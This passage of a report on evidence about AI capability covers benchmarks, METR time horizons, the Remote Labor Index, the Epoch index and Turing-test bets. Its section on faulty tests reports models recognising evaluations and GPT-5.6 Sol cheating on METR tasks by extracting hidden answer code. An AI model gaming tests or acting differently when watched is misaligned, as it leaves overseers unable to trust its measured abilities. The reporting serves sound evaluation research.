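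*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a much larger sample, 156 models on ten benchmarks, and again found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. But the sample includes both strong and weak models, so the shoe-size problem applies here too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a related objection, that such analyses wrongly treat a model's size as an ability.

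The studies also find different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to the choice of tests, because researchers have not yet established what range of tests would cover everything relevant in AI. For example, Burnell and colleagues included direct tests of next-word prediction, which formed a separate factor.

When models differ greatly in strength, there is good evidence that a shared factor underlies their different abilities, so a model that clearly beats an old one on a serious test will probably beat it on most others. A single test result is much less useful for predicting how the current leading models differ. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared the leading models of July and August 2026 and found that each clearly trailed another in at least one category.

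Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to satisfy customers. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only a deep world would make a good score on one test evidence about a task that no developer had prepared for.

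Epoch AI found slight evidence of the contingent world in a weak second component. Models that scored highly on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on that kind of computer work, and the resulting skill apparently didn't carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be whether scores on a really unusual task follow the shared factor, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

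None of these analyses included a score for seeming human, and such a score may not correlate with the shared factor. ELIZA and GPT-4o won about equally often in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between passing for human and standard measures of performance. A model's mathematics score therefore likely predicts its programming ability better than its win rate in a Turing test does.

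### Uneven profiles

Even a perfect correlation across models doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Conversation | Arithmetic | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Newer model | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Newest model | 90 | 80 | 25 |

Each pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, so anyone who knows how the models rank in conversation also knows how they rank on long projects. But the newest model fails three-quarters of the projects. To estimate that failure rate from the model's conversation, an observer would need to know how the two scores were related in similar models. Ordinary users don't have this information and may use what they know about people instead.

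Real systems also have uneven profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several recent systems. Knowledge of facts and meanings, language, and social understanding were among the strongest. Planning actions, working out how to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. Some systems were better overall, but the order was much the same in all of them. Memory and planning have no natural common unit, so the ranking partly depends on how researchers scale the tests. If the ranking is roughly right, ordinary conversation mostly shows the abilities these systems are best at, so people who judge a system by talking to it will tend to overestimate its other abilities.

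The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI capabilities "jagged" because the same systems do very well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Users can work around a weakness if they know where it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't easily tell which of their own tasks it will get wrong.

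Some of this unevenness occurs within a single subject. Exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. If it doesn't, it may pass the exam without grasping the concept.

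To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong in about 27% of cases (the published failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly noted that they didn't.

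A user who heard only the definitions would have greatly overestimated these models. The comparison with people is less reliable because it assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy in an exam but still fail to recognize it in a friend's story.

The seven models are also old for late 2026, and no one seems to have published results from the same test on the current leading models. Models that now solve open problems in mathematics can clearly apply many of the concepts they define, so the 2025 failure rates are probably out of date. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), in which researchers altered definitions of software terms to make them wrong. Every model tested accepted 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both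 reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model identified the problem and then dismissed it, or filled in the missing part itself. These are counts of selected failures, not error rates, but they show that some gaps of this kind remained in 2026.

### When a failure misleads

People can also make the three-step inference in reverse. They see a machine fail at something easy, reason that a person who failed at it would be incompetent, and conclude that the machine is incompetent too. This error may be just as tempting. In Vafa and colleagues' study, people were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people lowered their estimates about five points more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one. But ChatGPT failed easy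 and hard problems about equally often, so failing an easy problem was no stronger evidence of incompetence.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside the laboratory, among potential users of an AI that gave parenting advice. Answers that were further from what a person would expect to hear, though no less informative, reduced trust more and made people less likely to use the AI again. An odd mistake may therefore put people off more when a chatbot seems very human, because they are judging it by human standards.

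In a well-known failure, leading chatbots for a time miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which a young child can count. Language models receive text as tokens, which often cover several letters, so the task was harder for them than for someone looking at the word. The mistake was very weak evidence about their ability to write a program or summarise a contract.

In 2022 the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argued that researchers reacting to hype often played down the successes of language technology, and so made false statements about its limits. He called this underclaiming. One of his examples was a 2017 study in which a misleading extra sentence badly reduced systems' scores on reading comprehension. Later papers kept citing the result as a fact about current systems, although much better ones had replaced those the study tested. Bowman thought that researchers who underclaimed would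 lose credibility when they warned about real harms, and would leave society less prepared for rapid progress.

It is still common to judge AI's current limits by old results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, lists areas where people keep an advantage over AI. Its evidence includes a 2024 finding that the best AI agents completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company. That may have been accurate at the time, but agents have improved so much since that it is poor evidence of what they can't do in 2026. The same caution applies to ChatGPT's 2023 maths scores and GPT-4o's failed rhymes.

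A machine can also fail a test because the test prevents it from showing an ability it has. To make comparisons fairer, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under equivalent constraints. Programs that label images, for instance, sometimes give a confident label to a pattern that looks meaningless to people. But the program has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the pattern meaningless. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such images and asked them to guess the program's label from a set of options, the participants did much better than chance.

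Comparisons between people and language models have similar problems. Some studies found that models were worse than people at understanding sentences with nested clauses. In 2022, the researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and a lot of practice, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

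*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions another disputed case, a 2025 report that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. A critic, Alex Lawsen, replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and others required answers longer than the models were allowed to produce. The review still maintains that people do better than AI on unfamiliar problems in several other benchmarks, so the flaws in one experiment don't settle whether the weakness is real. A failure is much better evidence of a missing ability if the model had clear instructions, a solvable problem and enough room to answer.

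The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf divide such errors into two kinds. Evaluators may overlook an obstacle that keeps a model from using an ability it has, as in the study of nested sentences. Or they may dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. A strange method of adding numbers, for instance, counts against a model only if the method fails on new kinds of sums.

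## Tests that measure more than conversation

In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing tests, judges picked GPT-5 over a real person in 59% of games. When other researchers gave GPT-5 a set of freelance projects, it completed 1.7% of them to a professional standard. The two teams set the model up differently and may have used different versions of it, but few people would have guessed such a low completion rate from the Turing test result.

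### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects to test AI agents, which can run programs and edit files as well as talk. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to buy samples of their past work, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checks. Each project has a written brief, the files the freelancer started from and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include architecture, product design, video games, audio editing and data analysis. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

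An agent gets the project's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority of the evaluators accept the agent's work.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of deliverables to be poor in quality and 36% incomplete. Some agents submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and simple interactive charts.

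This was seven months after Jones and Bergen reported the first time a model passed a three-party Turing test. That model, GPT-4.5, was not among the six agents, so we don't know how it would have done. Several of the six were newer and stronger, however.

The gap then narrowed quickly, which showed that the 2.5% was not a lasting limit on AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released 13 months later, in November 2026, lists an automation rate of 41.3%. It also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous version. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 runs from about 35% to 48%, so its lead over the others is too large to be luck.

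Any score depends partly on the software around the model. Mazeika and colleagues let developers choose their own set-up, and GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer by mouse and screen.

The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need conversation with the client, teamwork or physical labour, and those whose results take time to appear. Most of these omissions probably raise the agents' scores. But the index also leaves out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily check it in a web browser, and this may lower the scores, since current models are good at programming.

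The evaluators who grade the projects know which work is the freelancer's, so their opinion of AI may influence them in either direction. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves. The freelancer's version also counts as a success by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of it, so a perfect score is a higher standard than an ordinary professional would reach.

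### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at every task. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs:

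chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, so the length of task a user can give it depends heavily on how reliable it needs to be.

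The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, but people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but most jobs are messier. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the code may finish it much sooner.

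The figures are also becoming less exact, because the best models now solve most of the tasks. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

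The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

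Equal proportional gains in task length are also not equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

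In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

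Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though a chatbot can talk very fluently about both tasks.

Some critics think the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that at 80% success, the METR-style horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is probably right that the horizons are too long, since METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier tasks. The size of the gap is much less certain,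 because he extrapolated the METR-style horizons from another index instead of using measured ones, and because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to bad requests. If one request in five were impossible as stated, even a perfect assistant could only just reach 80%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. This helps in comparing old and new models, which may have no informative test in common. Epoch AI finds that models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, reaching scores too high to tell them apart.

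The index links them through models that took several tests, as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and finds the values that best fit this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

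The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to its overview, the index used 41 benchmarks by June 2026. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark where Astra would score 50%, a model five points higher would score about 60% if scores rose with the index as steeply as they do on WeirdML, and about 74% if they rose as steeply as on ARC-AGI.

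A single score hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* analyses an earlier version of the index, in which Astra led with 166 overall. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index also covers only what somebody has turned into a benchmark. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but that doesn't guarantee good work on a task unlike any of the benchmarks.

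In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### One model on four scales

GPT-5 has scores on all three measures and a win rate in the Turing test. The table compares its results with the latest figures for models released after Jones and Bergen's study.

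| Measure | GPT-5 | Newer model, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in 15-minute Turing tests | 59% | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

METR changed its tasks between the two horizons, so they can only be compared roughly. But all three measures of work still had far to rise after GPT-5, even though judges already could not identify it as the machine. A Turing test would therefore have shown little of AI's progress between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

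In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. AI systems proved several other famous conjectures that year. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how pleasantly its author writes, and a program can check it line by line. These results show that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, which small talk could not have shown. They don't show whether the same models can draw a floor plan to match a sketch.

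### Developers who felt faster

In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that tested people's judgments of AI systems they had used for real work. Weeks of such use might seem a much better basis for judgment than a five-minute chat. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

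Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They misjudged the direction of the effect even though each had done tasks both with and without access to AI. One possible reason is that typing less feels like working faster, even when checking and correcting the AI's code takes up the time saved.

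The trial tested early-2025 tools on code that the programmers knew extremely well, where outside help is least useful, so it does not show that AI slows programmers down now. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

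METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because AI had become so useful that it biased the sample. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the remaining tasks were ones where AI helped less.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working alone.

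### Testing breadth directly

Freelance projects and software tasks test AI on samples of the work people do. Other researchers start from a list of mental abilities and test each one. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of how human mental abilities are related, and give each area 10% of the total score.

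"A Definition of AGI" gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nearly full marks for general knowledge, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person could talk to it for an hour without noticing this problem, because the model can reread everything in the current conversation. The next day, a human colleague would remember what they had learned, but the model would not.

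The total score is less informative than the profile of scores across areas. Equal weights are a convention, and adding the scores lets extra knowledge make up for having no memory, which it can't do in most jobs. The list of areas also comes from research on how people differ, so it may leave out abilities that nearly all people share. A machine may lack some of those abilities.

Google DeepMind proposed a similar framework in March 2026. It names ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, researchers would write tasks that they keep secret, give them to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, and report where each system falls in the range of human scores. Comparing systems with a range is clearly better than using a single "human level", because adults differ so much. The framework is a plan for measurement,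 and the company launched a public competition to create tests for five faculties where existing tests were weakest.

Testing a system on a sample of paid work shows whether it is useful for that work, but not which ability it lacks when it fails. Testing it against a list of abilities can help identify the missing one, but high marks on every item don't guarantee that the system can combine those abilities in a 30-hour project.

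### What can go wrong with these tests

A test that measures more than conversation can still measure the wrong thing. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues, with the help of 29 experts, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many were presented as measuring something abstract, such as reasoning, without an agreed definition of it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers also showed how borrowed questions can mislead. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't show how the model copes with awkward numbers.

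Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured its effect by writing new questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't justify dismissing every high score. It is still a reason to write new questions, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to avoid it.

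Models can also recognise tests. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score won't reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

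Some models go further and exploit the test itself. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
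|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Breaking into a test takes skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure could understate its ability.

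### What makes a test trustworthy

Evidence is calibrated when people know its strength well enough that beliefs based on it come true about as often as they should. No existing test does everything right, but their faults suggest seven rules:

- Draw the tasks at random from the whole range the claim covers. If builders or testers choose them, they will tend to choose the part of the range that they know best.
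- Use items the system can't have met before, since a remembered answer doesn't show how it would handle a new question.
- Report every run, including failed ones and those of abandoned versions, and say how cheating counted. Readers can't otherwise tell a typical result from a lucky one.
- Hide from the graders which work came from a machine. People who know will mark partly according to what they expect of AI.
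- Give the same tasks to competent people and to a weak program. The people's score shows what a good result looks like, and the program's score shows how much a system can get without the ability in question.
- Choose judges who know the subject and how such systems fail, then give them time and a reward for finding faults, which small talk rarely exposes.
- State the margin of error, so that nobody mistakes a lead of one or two projects for a real difference.

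An example with invented figures shows how much these rules matter. A town council is considering an assistant whose maker says it can answer any question from residents. The assistant might be broad, answering 90% of all questions correctly, or narrow, prepared by its builders for rubbish collection, parking and local tax. These subjects make up 40% of residents' questions. The narrow assistant gets 90% of those right but only 20% of the rest, or 48% overall. Before any test, the council thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is broad.

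In the first version of the test, an official chats with the assistant for five minutes and asks five questions, all about rubbish, parking and tax because those come to mind first. The assistant passes if at least four answers are right. Both kinds of assistant pass 92% of the time, so the council can't use a pass to tell which kind it has.

| Version of the test | Broad assistant passes | Narrow assistant passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is broad, after a pass |
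|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions on the three familiar subjects | 92% | 92% | 1 | 20% |
| 5 questions drawn at random from residents' letters | 92% | 16% | 5.6 | 58% |
| 20 random questions, 16 needed, hurried graders | 99% | 6% | 16 | 80% |
| 20 random questions, 16 needed, careful graders | 96% | 0.4% | 270 | 99% |

Choosing the questions at random improves the five-minute chat more than any other change, and it takes almost no extra effort. Asking 20 questions instead of five also helps a great deal, but much of the benefit depends on the graders. The hurried graders in the third row accept a quarter of all wrong answers, which is lenient, though many of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were more lenient still. Careful graders make a pass about 17 times stronger as evidence.

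Unreported attempts can remove most of a test's value as evidence. If the maker of a narrow assistant privately tries ten versions in front of the hurried graders and announces only a success, the chance that at least one version passes is 47%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to about 2, and the council should have only 35% confidence in the claim. This calculation assumes that the ten attempts are independent. Trying very similar versions would increase the maker's chance of a success by less.

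The council should also give the 20 questions to its staff and to a simple program that searches the council's website for keywords. If the program gets 16 right, the questions are too easy to show much about the assistant. If experienced staff get only 12, either the questions are unreasonably hard or the official answers are wrong. Mixing all three sets of answers before grading keeps the graders from knowing which are the assistant's.

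Suppose the assistant answers 17 of 20 questions correctly. The council can now be fairly sure that it isn't the narrow kind, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 64% to 95%. This result justifies a longer trial, but not letting the assistant answer residents unsupervised. The council would need to ask roughly 200 questions to estimate its accuracy to within about five percentage points.

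## What forecasters and policymakers have counted as evidence

Forecasters, bettors and regulators often have to say in advance what will count as evidence about AI. Forecasters and bettors need a definition of "general AI" to make useful predictions about when it will arrive, and regulators have to define which products a rule covers so that companies can obey it. Several of these definitions rely on a conversation or the ability to produce language.

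### A "weakly general" AI

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), it asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal, the prize for text alone that nobody ever won;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
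- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, working from images of the pages and after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. This requirement makes the question a better test of breadth than a conversation alone.

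People disagree about how many of the four criteria AI has already met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three as met by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only a video game from 1984. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues instead that the Turing test is the hardest criterion, because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail.

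Mollick's count can't settle the question because he credits three different systems. GPT-4.5 also passed a Turing test in five-minute games, while Loebner judges had 25 minutes from 2010 onwards. Outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit on SAT exams in its training data, because developers train language models on so much text from the web.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, a betting market that copies Metaculus's rules, lists three ways to settle its question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The developers' statement is much weaker evidence than a demonstration, because developers know which attempts failed and have a reason not to mention them.

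The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. The table shows more recent medians for this question and for a harder Metaculus question about "general AI".

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
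|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The question was still open when January 2026 ended. In the most recent of these forecasts, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive between September 2026 and November 2029, with a 25% chance that it would arrive earlier and a 25% chance that it would arrive later or not at all.

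Between February and October 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved at least nine months later, although AI improved quickly and GPT-4.5 passed its three-party test. One likely reason is that the answer depends both on what AI can do and on when somebody runs a suitable test. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, yet Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021 and eventually resolved it as "Ambiguous".

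### Longer tests and a $20,000 bet

The question about general AI replaces the Loebner test with a harder one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the rules, under which the conversation lasts two hours, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and solve interview-level programming problems. These criteria remove most of the usual restrictions, including the one that limits the test to conversation.

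The criteria require the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single well-designed demonstration is enough to show that it can. This is a weakness because the value of a selected success depends on how many other attempts failed first.

A separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), concerns conversation alone. The test must also last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human witnesses must have expert knowledge of AI and how it fails. The judges must try their best to expose the machine, and the witnesses to seem human. The pass mark is lenient, though. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human witnesses, so an AI that seems less human than most of the people could still pass. In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029.

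The best-known bet on the Turing test is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if he wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

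1. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all.
3. Each judge says whether each witness is human or a machine, then ranks all four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

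Kapor stresses that judges may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even externally. So a judge could not use software like GPTZero, which identified the human in Jones and Bergen's transcripts far more often than people did.

Three judges is a very small panel. If a machine has a one in three chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, it will fool at least two of the three in 26% of trials. Each session includes at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If one is enough, the machine has a 59% chance of fooling at least two judges in at least one of three trials. The ranking rule would lower both figures, but supporters can pay for extra sessions before the final one in 2029.

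The table compares the four tests.

| Test | Restrictions it removes | Restrictions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal | Set topics, the ban on trick questions | Text only; 25 minutes; judges need no expertise |
| Metaculus, general AI | Short time, text only, polite questions, talk without action | One success is enough |
| Metaculus, long and informed | Short time, inexpert judges, half-hearted human witnesses | Witnesses only have to converse |
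| Kurzweil and Kapor | Short time, limits on subject | Text only; three judges, who need no expertise and can't use AI |

Kapor and Kurzweil disagree about what a conversation can reveal. Kapor argues that much human knowledge comes from having a body and emotions, and that people never write it down. A machine that learns from books would therefore lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could find the gaps. Kurzweil replies that tricks could not get a machine through a well-designed test without fully human intelligence, and that a machine that reached this level would soon go far beyond it.

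Language models have already weakened both arguments. They learned from text to talk convincingly about everyday life, which Kapor thought books could not teach, although nobody has tested them under the bet's full rules. They also came to surpass most people at mathematics and programming without first passing a two-hour test, so Kurzweil was wrong about the order of events, though his date may still turn out to be right. He also expected the software to come largely from detailed study of the brain, but developers did not build these models that way.

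*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil dismissed Eugene Goostman's claimed pass of the Turing test and expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he was keeping to his forecast of around 2029.

In October 2025, Metaculus users answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test by that date. The Metaculus forecast for the long, informed test implies a chance of only 50% to 75% by the same date. The requirement for expert judges may explain the difference, but different people also answered the two questions.

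Neither date is a forecast of when AI will change the economy. Judges might still recognise a machine by its style long after it has taken over much office work, and a machine that passes the test might be too expensive to employ. Some bettors on Manifold's *AGI When?* add that nobody plans to run a high-quality test and that developers don't train their models to pose as people. A late date could therefore reflect a lack of interest in the test.

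### How well people have predicted AI

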